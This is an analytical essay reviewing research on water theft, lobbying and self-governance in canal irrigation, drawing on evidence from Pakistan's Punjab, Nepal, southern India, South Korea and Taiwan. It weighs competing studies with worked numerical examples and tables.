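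A shift of one standard deviation in influence, which is nearly a doubling, had these estimated effects on the gaps in water and land prices:

| Balance of influence | Head's advantage in water | Head's advantage in land price |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation towards the head | 39 | 20 |
| Average | 27 | 11 |
| One standard deviation towards the tail | 15 | 3 |

The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages when the gap is small. An advantage of 27 log points means the head's ratio was about 31 percent higher than the tail's. This is much more than 8 percent because averaging logarithms gives great weight to channels with nearly dry tails. Suppose nine of ten channels share their water equally, and in the other one the tail gets 7 percent of what the head gets. By simple averages, the heads then get about 10 percent more than the tails, but averaging logarithms gives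 a gap of 30 percent.

The tail's influence mattered at least as much as the head's. When Jacoby and Mansuri estimated the two effects separately, a 10 percent increase in influence at the head widened the gap in water by about 1.4 percent, and the same increase at the tail narrowed it by about 2.3 percent. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant, which is consistent with the model, in which only relative influence matters.

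The land prices help rule out another explanation, that farmers at the head of the canal sell some of their water to those at the tail. If they did, head land would still cost more, because its owners would receive the payments, but the premium would not depend on who had more influence.

The evidence also gave little support to several other explanations. Unequal landholding can make farmers less willing to cooperate, but allowing for inequality along the channel barely changed the results. Better groundwater near the head could raise land prices, as Anwar's argument suggests, and larger landowners can more easily afford wells. But allowing for the number of wells did not weaken the effect of influence on land prices, and wells cannot explain the canal readings.

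The possibility that good water attracts large landowners is harder to dismiss. Jacoby and Mansuri point out that farmers had bought only 1.4 percent of Punjab's farmland over ten years, so landholdings change slowly. But the canals are old, and even slow buying could have concentrated land ownership at the better-watered end over several generations. Some of the estimated effect may therefore reflect water's influence on who owns the land.

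The *patwaris'* valuations also call for some caution, because the *patwaris* had so few sales to go by that they may have valued land near powerful families highly out of habit.

Influence did not simply move wealth from poor farmers to rich ones. When Jacoby and Mansuri removed the effect of unequal influence from land values, the concentration of land wealth hardly changed. Extra water at an outlet also benefits a powerful family's poorer neighbours, as it did on the Tungabhadra canal.

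### Does lobbying cancel out?

Azam and Rinaudo reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that theft stays the same however responsive politicians are to lobbying. They took the lack of an effect from office-holders' land in Chishtian as support for this.

The two models agree that greater responsiveness does not change the amount of theft. In Jacoby and Mansuri's model, if superiors pay twice as much attention to both groups, *θ* stays the same and so does theft. Azam and Rinaudo get their result partly by definition, because they assume that greater responsiveness leaves the chance of inspection unchanged once both sides have adjusted their efforts. Theft in their model depends on that chance, so it cannot change either.

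Jacoby and Mansuri instead vary which side the superiors prefer to listen to. A politician who favours head-enders would make an inspection less likely for any given amount of lobbying, which would increase theft under Azam and Rinaudo's own formula. An outlet where a member of parliament owns land surely reflects favouritism more than general responsiveness, so the missing effect in Chishtian does not support the claim that lobbying cancels out.

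The Chishtian survey might have missed an effect for a simpler reason. It recorded whether an outlet had a politician among its landowners, but the regression did not include the influence of the farmers downstream. If those farmers had a politician too, the two politicians might well have offset each other. Jacoby and Mansuri, by contrast, measured influence at both ends.

The evidence about water differs less than the theories do. In both studies, large landholders mattered and holding office had no detectable effect on water. Jacoby and Mansuri tested whether land mattered more if it belonged to families that had held political, hereditary, Irrigation Department or senior civil positions. They found no sign of this in the flow data, but such families made up only 0.6 percent of the total, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

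Holding office did seem to matter for land prices. In one version of the estimates, an office-holding family with 50 acres had as much weight as an ordinary family with about 280. But if office raised land prices by bringing more water, the gauges should have shown some trace. Perhaps influential families also raise prices by attracting roads or protection to their neighbourhoods. The published version of the research, *Enforcement for sale* (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2020), measures political influence by land ownership, which is the safer choice.

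The Chishtian measurements are better evidence that someone tampered with a particular outlet, but they come from one area in one month. The Punjab study is much broader and includes the effects of siphons, cut banks and neglected silt as well as enlarged outlets. But it cannot separate these effects, and some of the shortage at the tail may be due to unsteady flow. No one observed the lobbying, either. An official might give powerful farmers at the head more water out of fear of them, even if the two sides never competed to influence his superiors. But that fear would not easily explain why large landowners at the tail also made a difference, and their effect is the best evidence that pressure from the tail restrains theft.

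Azam and Rinaudo see lobbying as a waste and would like to protect inspections from political interference, though they doubt anyone could manage it in Pakistan. Their proposal makes sense if inspectors would come even when nobody complained. In Jacoby and Mansuri's model, nobody acts against the official unless the tail complains, so superiors who ignored all lobbying would leave the theft in place. This supports Wade's warning against shutting politicians out of irrigation while engineers still control the gates.

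Even a wealthy complainant may have too little influence to win. Dialogue Earth interviewed Bilal Israel Khan, who has 500 acres at the tail of a canal in the Rahim Yar Khan district of Punjab. That would have put him among the largest landowners on most of the channels in the survey. He accused the army of colluding in water theft through an enlarged outlet on land it owned in a neighbouring village. Hundreds of farmers in the area regularly protested, and farmers' associations said that police had booked 50 of them after the latest protest. An Irrigation Department employee said that people caught stealing water paid a fine of about seven dollars and walked past the office the next day.

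## Do canals run by their own users serve the tail better?

Farmers at the tail of a state canal can only appeal to the department, the police or a politician, as Bilal Israel Khan did without much success. Many smaller canals have no department above them. Their users decide who gets water and when, choose and pay the people who patrol the channel, and settle their own disputes. Here, a "self-governed canal" means one whose users do all of these things.

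Adding a farmers' committee to a state canal does not make it user-run. If the department still sets the schedule, employs the patroller and decides whom to prosecute, the committee can ask for water but can do little if the patroller sells it. Where farmers pay the patroller out of their own harvest, they can stop paying if the patroller sells their water.

Ostrom and Gardner (1993) argue in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* that people who share a resource frequently make rules to restrain themselves, and that the rules work. Many analysts used to doubt that self-government could last. As Ostrom and Gardner describe this view, users are trapped in a free-for-all and cannot write such rules, so the government should take over. Much of the evidence comes from Nepal, where farmers built most of the canals until the 1950s and government agencies have built many since.

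### Water at the tail of 231 systems

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, began studying Nepali canals in 1989. Her team put 135 existing case studies into a database with a common format, then visited 80 systems to fill gaps, check the earlier coding and add new cases. *Farmer and Government Organized Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (Shivakoti and Ostrom, 1993) compared 127 systems across the country's three main types of terrain. The database later grew to 231 systems, 183 managed by farmers and 48 by government agencies.

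In her keynote speech *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed Systems*, Ostrom reported that 53 percent of the farmer-managed systems delivered adequate and predictable water to the tail, compared with 11 percent of the agency-managed ones. The farmers' canals were also in better repair for their type, lost less water between head and tail, and supported more crops a year. Yet most of the agencies' canals had steel gates and cement linings, while many farmers relied on dams of mud and wood.

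The gap was also wide in winter and spring, when Nepali rivers are lower than in the monsoon and it is harder to get water to the tail. Regmi (2008), in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, cites Ostrom and Gardner's finding that farmer-managed systems were about three times as likely as agency-managed ones to have abundant water at the tail in those seasons.

Wai Fung Lam, a member of Ostrom's group, analysed the 127-system version of the data in a 1998 book. According to Regmi's summary, farmers followed the rules closely in more than half of the farmer-managed systems and a fifth of the agency-managed ones. Rule-breaking was minor in nine out of ten farmer-managed systems and half of the agency-managed ones. Farmers also trusted one another nearly twice as much where they ran the canal themselves.

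Nearly half of the farmers' canals still failed to get adequate, predictable water to the tail. The figure for agency canals is also imprecise, since 11 percent of 48 is only about five canals. If five more had succeeded, the share would have been 21 percent, still far below the farmers' 53 percent.

### Why farmers at the head hold back

Ostrom's main explanation is that head-enders on these canals need the tail-enders' labour. Floods wash away the mud and wood dams, so farmers have to repair or rebuild them, often every spring, before anyone gets water. Head-enders usually cannot do this alone. All the farmers meet each year to agree on who will work and how they will share the water. Tail-enders can refuse to work on a canal that leaves them dry.

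Suppose the ten-outlet canal from the lobbying example depends on a dam of this kind. Each outlet's first unit of water is worth 1.5, and a second adds 0.5. Rebuilding the dam takes 100 days of work, and the farmers at each outlet can spare at most 12. Farmers at the five head outlets can supply 60 days, so they need 40 from the tail. If they insist on taking two units per outlet, the tail-enders stay at home, the dam isn't rebuilt and nobody gets water. If they take one unit per outlet, the dam is rebuilt and each outlet gets water worth 1.5.

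Now suppose the government builds permanent headworks that need only 20 days of upkeep. The head-enders can manage that without help, so they take two units each, and the total value of the water falls from 15 to 10, as in the earlier example. The new headworks save 80 days of work, but the farmers as a group are worse off unless those days are worth more than 5.

The yearly repairs also give head-enders in Nepal a reason to keep their promises. Private bargains failed in Chishtian because a farmer upstream could take a neighbour's money and then steal the water anyway. Head-enders in Nepal could also break their promise once the dam was up, but they would need the tail-enders' help with repairs again the following spring.

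Lam's results broadly fit this explanation. He found that systems with permanent headworks did worse on every measure, including water delivery at the tail. Lining had the opposite effect, because a lined canal loses less water and the head-enders still need help. This makes it harder to blame modern engineering in general. But governments may have built permanent headworks mainly on rivers that kept destroying the farmers' dams, in which case the worse performance would partly reflect the difficult sites.

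Fees could in principle create the same dependence as labour. If a canal's upkeep relied on fees from everyone it served, its managers would lose revenue when the tail ran dry. Ostrom points out that Nepal's agencies did not uniformly collect fees or spend them on the canal they came from, so managers did not depend on the tail-enders' money either. Lam (1996), in *Improving the performance of small-scale irrigation systems*, concluded that agencies usually gave irrigators few incentives to take part in management, and that their inaction often led to poor performance.

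State provision may also weaken cooperation because villagers can no longer punish someone by cutting off their water. Mazur's *Sharing Risk to Avoid Tragedy* models villagers who share irrigation and also help one another through bad years, and estimates the model for three villages in rural India. The two kinds of cooperation strengthen each other when villagers can regulate access to the water, but a central authority harms cooperation when it supplies water that nobody can be kept from using.

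### Size, terrain and the canals that failed

Farmer-managed canals are usually smaller than state canals, and a few hundred people who know one another can agree more easily than thousands of strangers. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which paid for much of the Nepali fieldwork, raised this objection early on. Ostrom's team therefore added larger farmer-managed systems and smaller agency-managed ones to compare the two kinds at similar sizes. The new cases strengthened the earlier results. According to Ostrom, farmer-managed systems still did better after the researchers controlled for size, slope and other physical features, although she gave no figure in her speech for the remaining gap.

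Those controls cover only the range of sizes in the data. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report in *Unequal Irrigators* that the average system in Lam's sample irrigated 399 hectares and had 585 users. The Tungabhadra Left Bank Canal is about 600 times as large. In a paper published with Ostrom's speech, Norman Uphoff cites the Chhatis Mauja scheme in Nepal as proof that farmers can run a large system for many decades. But the Nepali averages don't show that farmers could take over a canal the size of the Tungabhadra.

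The river matters as well as the size. Regmi's own research covered 74 farmer-managed systems in Chitwan, in southern Nepal. Some drew on gently sloping rivers that flow east or west all year, and others on steep, seasonal rivers that run south from the hills and keep changing course. Every system on the gentle rivers could take water for more than nine months a year, compared with one in four on the steep rivers. Crop production was 25 percent better on the gentle rivers, and the canals' physical condition 18 percent better. Farmers managed all of these systems, so if agencies tended to get the worse rivers, some of the agencies' poor record is due to the rivers. Controlling for slope would remove part of that bias, but perhaps not all of it.

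Farmers on the difficult rivers also followed their rules more closely. Hardship seems to have given them more reason to organise, even though they had less water to share.

Another problem is that a survey of existing canals leaves out the worst farmer-managed ones but includes the worst agency-managed ones. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson note that if farmers cannot organise themselves, or quarrel too badly, their canal will no longer exist when the researcher arrives. A badly run agency canal can survive for decades on government money.

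By a rough calculation, this bias could explain the whole gap only if about 380 farmer-managed systems had failed to serve their tails and then disappeared for every 100 that survived. Of every 100 survivors, 53 served their tails, and adding 380 failures would lower that share to the agencies' 11 percent. That many failures seems unlikely, so the missing canals probably explain only part of the gap. The calculation does not address the possibility that cooperative villages were more likely to build canals in the first place and the government stepped in elsewhere.

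The Chiregad project in western Nepal helps answer that objection, because the land and the farmers stayed the same. Five farmer-managed systems had supplied five villages with adequate water. The Department of Irrigation replaced them with one system that had permanent headworks and cement-lined canals, and appointed a users' committee that included none of the previous water managers. Afterwards, only three of the villages received water consistently. Ostrom chose the case to illustrate her argument, and one failure cannot show what usually happens, but a worse site or less cooperative farmers cannot explain this one.

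More recent studies have looked at fewer canals in greater detail. Pariyar, Lovett and Snell, in *Inequality of access in irrigation systems of the Mid-Hills of Nepal*, surveyed 199 households on one farmer-managed canal, one agency-managed canal and one under joint management. The farmers' canal was mostly unlined and had the least promising source, a seasonal stream. The agency's canal drew on a lake and had a cement lining. Related research on the same three kinds of management found that farmers on the farmer-managed system had significantly better access to water. But the farmers' canal was also the smallest of the three in the survey, at 341 hectares, and the oldest by more than half a century. With only one canal of each kind, it is impossible to separate the effect of management from the canals' other differences.

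*Tapping irrigation potential*, from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, also compares three systems in western Nepal. The association on the farmer-managed canal was more accountable and better informed than the other two, but it was less effective at large repairs. A group of farmers can clear silt and rebuild a mud dam, but may be unable to replace a major structure after a flood.

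Self-government probably helped the tail on small and medium-sized canals in Nepal, but by less than the difference between 53 and 11 percent.

### Villages that organised under a state canal

Farmers can also govern themselves inside a large state system. Wade's *Village Republics* (1988) examined why some villages in Andhra Pradesh jointly managed their water and grazing land while others nearby did not. Its canal villages all drew on a large government-run system, so the presence of a state canal cannot explain the differences between them.

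Wade's chapter in *Making the Commons Work* summarises evidence from 31 canal villages in Kurnool district. Eight had all four institutions he looked for: a village council, a common fund, guards to protect crops from animals and thieves, and "common irrigators" to share out the water. Eleven had some of these and twelve had none. No government body or charity had set up the village councils. They were separate from the official councils required by local government law, which barely functioned anywhere in the area.

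Nearly all the organised canal villages were in roughly the last third of a distributary. Water there was scarcer and less regular, so farmers stood to lose more of their crop if everyone took what they could. Villages further up had enough water and mostly did without common irrigators.

Soil also mattered, because the lower land had more black soil, which holds moisture well and leaves plenty of stubble after the harvest. Herders would pay to graze their sheep and goats on the stubble, but the animals could wander into standing crops. The lower villages therefore had more need to protect their crops and more money to pay for it. Wade also studied ten villages without canal irrigation, of which six had a council and eight had field guards. He concluded that villages organise in response to the risk of conflict and crop loss, and that irrigation alone does not make them do it.

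One village, which Wade calls K, had just over 3,000 people and a council that usually had nine members. The council spent about 10,000 rupees a year from its fund, when a male labourer earned about 4 rupees a day. Roughly half of this money came from grazing. Every four days the council auctioned the right to have a flock on one's land overnight, which farmers wanted for the manure. The herder and the fund each got half of the winning bid. Other villages sold licences to trade liquor or to catch fish in the village reservoir. The money paid the field guards and sometimes went towards wells, an animal clinic or a school.

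Selling these rights meant the council did not have to ask every landowner to contribute to the guards' wages. If asked, some would have delayed paying, hoping others would cover the cost.

Farmers took water as it came until the heavy rains ended in late September, when the common irrigators started work. Village K employed about twelve of them for up to two and a half months to water 1,200 acres of rice. Each field had to be "adequately wetted" and then got no more water until every other field below the same outlet had had its turn. Someone other than the field's owner had to judge what was adequate, which is one reason the village hired irrigators instead of relying on a timetable. In a drought, the council fined people 20 to 50 rupees for stealing water and rebuked them in public.

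At harvest, each farmer paid the irrigators in grain, in proportion to the area irrigated. The irrigators' pay did not come from the fund. Few farmers had much reason to refuse, since one who did could expect trouble with the water the next year.

### Dealing with the Irrigation Department as a village

These villages could share the water that reached them more fairly, but the department still controlled the gates, so getting more water meant influencing its staff or taking it from other villages. The common irrigators took some from other villages, for example by secretly blocking the outlets of villages higher up the canal. That helped the tail as a whole only if the upstream villages had been taking more than their share.

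A council that already handled money for the whole village was well placed to negotiate the bribes that tail villages paid to canal officials, and to stop farmers from leaving their neighbours to pay. But even when a village governed itself, officials could still sell water at its boundary.

Wade found it very hard to measure how much organisation helped, because he could not find similar villages with and without it. He said with some confidence only that output and fairness were higher in the organised villages than they would have been without their rules. A simple comparison would have been misleading, since the organised villages had the worst water supply. Selection probably makes the farmers' canals in Nepal look better than they are, but in Kurnool it would have hidden some of the benefit of organisation.

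Wade also suspected that the link between location and organisation would be weaker where the department spread shortages more evenly. The councils were partly making up for the department's failure to do so.

### Who made the rules in 48 communities?

A later survey, which the economist Pranab Bardhan published in 2000, found no sign that villages at the tail behaved differently, according to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson. It covered 48 irrigation communities, each in a different village, across six districts of Tamil Nadu. Half were on larger canal systems and half used village reservoirs. The average community had 53 households with a little over a third of a hectare each.

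Bardhan and Wade may disagree less than they seem to. Bardhan compared villages that were alike in other respects, but tail villages may cooperate more because they differ in those respects. The companion chapter *Water Community* (2000) reports more cooperation where a community had guards and where it was collectively at odds with other villages over water. Wade would expect both to be common at the tail. If the analysis already accounts for them, being at the tail may have little additional effect on cooperation.

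All 48 communities were officially under government control, but most ran their affairs by informal custom. Farmers who believed that all the farmers had made the rules together thought better of how their community shared water, and of their neighbours' compliance, than those who believed the village elite or the government had made the rules. Communities with jointly made rules also had the highest compliance. This supports the case for self-government, but the cause could run the other way, since farmers who see everyone obeying the rules may be more inclined to believe they had a say in them.

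Where landholdings were more unequal, the channels were in worse condition. Quarrels within villages were most common at middling levels of inequality. In very unequal villages, small farmers may have quarrelled less only because they expected to lose, as on the Tungabhadra canal. Inequality had no clear effect on how often people broke the water rules.

### Can a local elite run a canal fairly?

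Wade's councils were not democratic. Their members came from the dominant caste and the richer landowning families, and they relied on that standing to make people obey. Wade thought elected councils would have less influence over the powerful. This worked tolerably well because the leading families owned plots scattered across the village. A large landowner with one field beside an outlet often had another at the end of a different field channel, and so had an interest in getting water to both.

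The councils also avoided managing benefits that individuals could keep for themselves. When village K's council once tried to distribute rationed sugar, the disputes nearly ended the council. The council never tried to limit how much rice each household planted, even though that largely determined how scarce water would be.

In Bardhan's survey, members of the village elite broke the water rules more often than other farmers overall, but less often where they had written the rules themselves. Ostrom and Gardner describe a Nepali canal where the richer farmers were at the tail, and it was better maintained than canals where the tail-enders were poorer. This fits the finding from Punjab that large landowners at the tail helped bring water down to it.

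On other user-run canals, richer farmers have shaped the rules in their own favour. Jeff Dayton-Johnson studied 54 systems in central Mexico that were independent of the state. Where landholdings were more unequal, users were more likely to divide water in proportion to land instead of equally among households. Systems that used the proportional rule were also worse maintained. In Nepal, Lam found that where incomes were more unequal, water delivery was poorer and crop production lower. The related research in the Nepali hills found that tail-enders, small farmers, Dalits (who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste order), and households headed by women had weaker access to water.

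Shui Yan Tang compared 47 irrigation systems in 15 countries, using published case studies. Among the 27 where he could judge income differences, maintenance and rule-following were both high in 89 percent of the systems with small differences, but in only 17 percent of those with large ones. Some user-run canals performed well despite social and cultural divisions, but every divided canal run by an agency performed poorly. Few of the canals were divided, however, and the user-run canals with the worst divisions had probably collapsed before anyone could study them.

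### When richer farmers no longer need the canal

Farmers have less reason to cooperate if they can get water or income elsewhere. In Bardhan's survey, farmers in villages with better bus and telephone links to towns kept their channels in worse condition and broke the water rules more often. Farmers with another source of irrigation may also have broken the rules more often, but the evidence for this was weak.

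*Designing Collective Action* followed 213 farming households in six Tamil Nadu villages between 1979–80 and 2005–06. It found that private bore wells had weakened the incentive to manage water collectively, especially for richer farmers. A landowner with a well does not depend on neighbours to clear the canal and loses less if the tail-enders stop turning up for work. The state government gave farmers free electricity and did not regulate their use of wells, which made doing without the canal cheaper for those who could afford a well.

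## Why did state canals in South Korea and Taiwan work differently?

Public bodies, not farmers, also ran the main canals in South Korea and Taiwan, under governments that were authoritarian when Wade visited. Yet he thought the staff there shirked and cheated much less than those in South India. If he was right, state control alone cannot explain the trouble on Indian canals.

Wade studied Korean canals for three months in 1979 and paid short visits to Taiwan in 1979 and 1983. In *How to Make 'Street Level' Bureaucracies Work Better* (1992), he compared the Korean arrangements with those in Andhra Pradesh. His evidence is about how the organisations worked, and he did not measure how much water reached the tail in either country.

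### Two ways to employ a patroller

A Korean patroller did much the same job as an Indian one, cycling round an area of 100 to 150 hectares twice a day to open and shut the gates. The rules for employing them were almost exact opposites:

| | Andhra Pradesh | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Other work | Full-time job, so little time to farm | Must also be a farmer |
| Who chooses | The engineer in charge of the subdivision | Village heads nominate, the canal organisation approves |
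| Length of appointment | Permanent after probation | One year, renewable |
| Moves | To a new post every six years | None |
| Home | Cannot serve in the area around his native village | Must live and farm in the area he serves |

The Indian rules were supposed to make patrollers loyal to the department and keep them apart from local interests, but a wide social gap separated them from the engineers, and they identified much more closely with local people. Even so, farmers had no say in whether a patroller kept his job. In South Korea, a patroller who neglected the channel could lose his own crop, and the village heads could nominate someone else the following year.

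The Korean rules would not by themselves protect farmers at the end of a canal. A patroller who answers to the villages in his own area has good reason to get them extra water, even if the next area down the canal gets too little, so someone above him has to prevent that.

### A department of 40,000 and a local association

In Andhra Pradesh, one Irrigation Department with about 40,000 employees designed, built and ran the canals for the whole state. South Korea gave each canal system or watershed its own public body, called a Farmland Improvement Association. Despite the name, farmers had no formal control over these associations. A separate national organisation designed the larger works and supervised their construction, so association staff made their careers in running canals and had no big building contracts to award. Taiwan and Japan used a similar structure.

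The associations collected a fee for each irrigated hectare and paid most of their running costs from it. In the one Wade studied in detail, fees covered about 80 percent of those costs. If a tenth of its land had gone dry and the farmers there had stopped paying, the association would have had to find another 8 percent of its running costs elsewhere, while the Indian department would have lost no money in the same situation.

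Most of the staff were local people who stayed for their whole careers, whereas Indian engineers moved on within 20 months and had often paid for the post. Pay rose with length of service and depended little on the job. The government appointed the president of each larger association, who was normally the only outsider. Everyone usually ate in the same lunchroom, and the staff exercised together in front of the headquarters on Friday mornings. Wade found it hard to imagine the staff of an Indian subdivision doing the same.

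### Who knew what was happening on the canal?

In Andhra Pradesh, each foreman oversaw five or six patrollers, and each Supervisor oversaw four or five foremen. News from 20 to 30 patrollers therefore reached the Supervisor only through these foremen, and then had to pass through several more ranks. Staff at each level could decide what their superiors heard. This gave them more freedom to act as they liked, and many used it to make money.

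Korean associations made each of their other staff, including the male clerks, supervise one patroller on top of their normal work. Once or twice a week they rode out on a light motorcycle, without warning, to check that the patroller was there. On the way they stopped to talk to farmers, including farmers in other patrollers' areas. Staff at every level therefore learned about conditions on the canals. If a manager falsely claimed that a channel was full, a clerk who had just ridden past it could tell. An official who wanted to sell water would have had to hide the sale from many colleagues or involve them. The method was expensive, as Wade acknowledged, because so many staff spent so much time travelling.

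Taiwanese farmers did some of this monitoring themselves. *Bureaucratising Co-production* (Lam, Tang and Tang, 2021) describes how farmers who dealt with the local managers every day noticed misconduct and told the association about it through people they knew.

Close-knit local staff could also have protected one another while they all took bribes. Wade argues that this did not happen in South Korea because outsiders were watching. A team from the agriculture ministry came at least once a year, sometimes for several days, and examined both the accounts and the condition of the canals. The ministry also tracked fee collection, staffing and the balance between administrative and maintenance spending, and gave prizes to associations that did well. It did not always trust the associations to spend money sensibly. Wade explains in *The State and Irrigation Reform in South Korea* that in 1979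 the government gave canal managers a financial incentive to use resources more productively, although this went against the short-term interests of the associations' member farmers.

None of the checks Wade lists measured whether farmers at the end of the canal got their share of the water. Staff who rode along the channels every few days would have seen dry fields, but Wade does not say what they did about them.

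### Why farmers grab water, and when they might stop

In the "syndrome of anarchy" on Indian canals, farmers and officials let each other down because each side expects the other to do the same. Wade adds that villages can fall into this pattern with one another, even where the farmers within each village cooperate well.

Canal managers usually respond to water theft by asking for tougher penalties. Wade thought this would fail because legal enforcement works only when few people are inclined to break the rules. He wanted to know when farmers would follow the rules voluntarily.

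Many theorists treated irrigation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody cheated. A farmer would most like to take water freely while the others hold back. The next best outcome is that everyone holds back, then that everyone grabs, and the worst is to be the only one who holds back. If we score these outcomes 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first two rows of the table show the dilemma:

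| What the farmer does | Score if others start by holding back | Score if others are already grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Grabs, and the others do not react | 4 | 1 |
| Grabs, and the others soon copy | 2 | 1 |

As long as the others do not react, grabbing always scores one more than holding back. But Wade pointed out that a sensible farmer would consider whether the others might follow. Suppose they notice a third of the way through the season and start grabbing. The farmer then scores 4 for a third of the season and 1 for the rest, an average of 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back. Holding back is now the better choice if the others are also holding back, though grabbing is still better if they are already grabbing.

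The farmer's choice then depends on how likely the farmer thinks the others are to start by holding back. If the farmer puts that chance at *c*, holding back scores 3*c* on average and grabbing scores 2*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + *c*. Holding back is better when *c* is more than one half, so the farmer will wait for water if the others seem more likely than not to start by holding back.

This also means that smaller fines can help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an expected fine worth less than 1 makes no difference. Here, an expected fine of 0.4 lowers the confidence a farmer needs from 50 to 30 percent. Moderate enforcement could therefore be enough on a canal where farmers already partly trust one another and the staff.

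Wade called his argument hypothetical. He cited experiments in which ideas of fairness affected whether people contributed to a common good, but admitted that the experiments were far removed from canals. The argument is weakest for the farmers at the head of the canal, who matter most to those at the tail. A farmer at the first outlet loses no water when the farmers below start grabbing too, so the last row of the table does not apply. Farmers at the head need some other reason to hold back, such as the spring repairs in Nepal or a patroller who will close the gate. Farmers further down can be persuaded to hold back only if somebody is restraining those at the head.

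Wade therefore thought the government had to act first, by showing season after season that farmers who left the gates alone got the water they had been promised.

### Canals that need less trust

The small reservoirs that Wade proposed would let farmers rely less on the staff's word and mark clearly where the officials' job ended and the farmers' began. But the land for them costs money, and they often lose a lot of water, silt up, endanger health and hold too little to make up for a long interruption in supply. Japanese engineers built them on the Taoyuan canals in Taiwan during the colonial period but left them out of most other systems on the island, partly because the land around those systems was flatter. Engineers can instead store water in the canal itself, but that leaves no clear handover point.

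A cheaper change is to deliver water in large batches by a simple published rule. Farmers can easily tell whether the staff have followed it, and staff with little training are more likely to manage it. But the department can't then adjust deliveries to each farmer's needs. Wade thought this was worth accepting because officials with a lot of discretion over scarce water are likely to sell it.

He mentioned two other approaches. In Gujarat, in western India, the state sold water in bulk to all the farmers on a small channel, who shared it out and collected the fees themselves. But the channel served only about 400 acres of sugar cane, a valuable and low-risk crop. Engineers in France and Morocco used automatic gates that leave staff with much less to do. The gates reportedly cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, though this might add only 5 to 10 percent to the cost of the whole canal.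 They also need careful construction and a reliable supply of water at the head of the canal.

### What else was different about South Korea?

A typical Indian canal served 50,000 to 100,000 hectares or more from a single source, and water could take a week to reach the end. Few Korean systems served more than 10,000 hectares. The bigger East Asian systems were usually groups of smaller networks, each with its own water source, that could supplement one another's supply. Visiting every patroller twice a week is much easier on networks of this smaller size.

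South Korea also had more water for its land. Wade thought that its canals were not run very skilfully, and did not need to be, because farmers usually ran short of land before water. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, because it makes the Korean associations much weaker evidence that a public body can share out a severe shortage fairly. They are still good evidence that it can get its staff to turn up and maintain the channels.

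Politics and society differed too. South Korea had a disciplined, authoritarian government that faced a threat from the North. Wade suspected that people in the Korean countryside had also long trusted one another more than people in rural India did, but he knew of no evidence for this. Local recruitment may only have brought existing trust into the associations. He therefore recommended that India experiment with the Korean rules for patrollers and, more ambitiously, with separate bodies for each watershed.

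### Are local officials more honest in India?

The best evidence against relying on local staff comes from the Indian Administrative Service, which assigns each recruit to one state for life. For *Organization of the State*, Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2020) asked 831 senior civil servants, politicians, business leaders, journalists and heads of charities to rate the service's officers, and obtained scores for 1,472 of them.

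Nearly all recruits ask for their home state, and those with better examination results are more likely to get it, so a simple comparison would be biased in favor of officers who serve at home. Xu and colleagues avoided this bias by using a rule that recruits compete for places at home only with others from the same state and caste category who join in the same year. Recruits who happened to have no rival were 23 percentage points more likely to be assigned to their home state, for reasons unrelated to their ability.

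Officers posted to their home states because of this scored 0.28 points lower for effectiveness on a five-point scale, about half the gap between suspended officers and the rest. Respondents also considered them more corrupt and less able to resist improper political pressure. These ratings are opinions, but the home officers were also more likely to be under suspension at the time. An earlier version, *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (2018), found that new Chief Ministers favoured home officers from their own district for promotion, which suggests one way local ties can turn into political ones.

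The harm was concentrated in the more corrupt states and was greatest in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka. Elsewhere, officers serving in their home states did as well as outsiders or slightly better. Bhavnani and Lee (2017), in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance*, found that home-state officers improved public services on average, but only in districts where the public could more easily hold officials to account, for example because literacy was high or newspapers were widely read.

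These studies do not contradict Wade's account of South Korea, because an elite administrator in a state of tens of millions of people is in a very different position from a patroller whose neighbours can replace him the next year. But they suggest that an Indian state would be unwise to copy South Korea's local recruitment without also copying the yearly renomination and outside inspections. Village heads who are large landowners at the upstream end of a channel might choose a patroller who serves them.

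### South Korea absorbs its associations

The financial link between Korean farmers and canal staff was already breaking when Wade wrote in 1992 that the Indian and Korean systems had both stayed the same since their creation decades earlier. In 1987 the government had begun covering the associations' deficits to help farmers, who earned less than city workers. By the 1990s fees paid for only about 15 percent of costs, according to Kim (2004), in *Policy Issues for the Efficient Management of Agricultural Water in Korea*.

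In 2000 the government merged the 104 associations, their federation and a national development corporation into one public corporation with about 7,000 employees. It also ended the fees that farmers on the corporation's canals had paid since 1908, as Lee and Kim recount in *Study on the Principle of Cost Recovery for Agricultural Water*. The corporation both built new works and ran canals, a combination that Wade had criticised in India. Farmers on schemes under 50 hectares kept their own irrigation clubs and still had to pay, which they complained was unfair.

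Farmers did less of the voluntary upkeep after the merger. *An Analysis of Introduction of Public Irrigation Management System and Its Impacts* (Shin, Satoh and colleagues, 2012) blames this on farmers' exclusion from decisions, though Kim points out that farmers were also getting older and communities weaker. *A Study on the Establishment of Governance for Water-Saving in Agricultural Water* (Lee and Choi) reports that by 2021 many farmers regarded the water as free and unlimited, and the authorities could not penalise those who took it without permission or damaged the channels. But Shin and colleagues found that the national corporation was better at settling how to move water between river basins.

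It is hard to say whether farmers at the end of the canal lost water. Kim reported that on many systems less than half of the irrigation water reached the land it was meant for, but many of those canals were old and unlined, and he gave no earlier figure for comparison. Officials measured the water used in each irrigated area only until 1999, so the measurements that would best show how the merger affected deliveries may not exist.

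### Patronage and nationalisation in Taiwan

Politicians used Taiwan's irrigation associations for their own ends long before the state took them over. Lam and colleagues describe how the ruling Nationalist Party won over local leaders with association jobs, construction contracts and other benefits, and how association staff helped deliver votes. Much of the government's funding for the associations went on rent-seeking. Some of the small canal-lining projects were mainly favours to local factions.

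This resembles the Indian trade in contracts and posts, but specialists long admired Taiwan's associations for managing water well. The party had strong reasons to keep the water flowing, since it needed rice to feed the island and the goodwill of the farmers who grew it. An official who left villages unsure of their water would have damaged both. Political patronage in canal irrigation therefore does not always lead officials to create shortages and sell relief from them.

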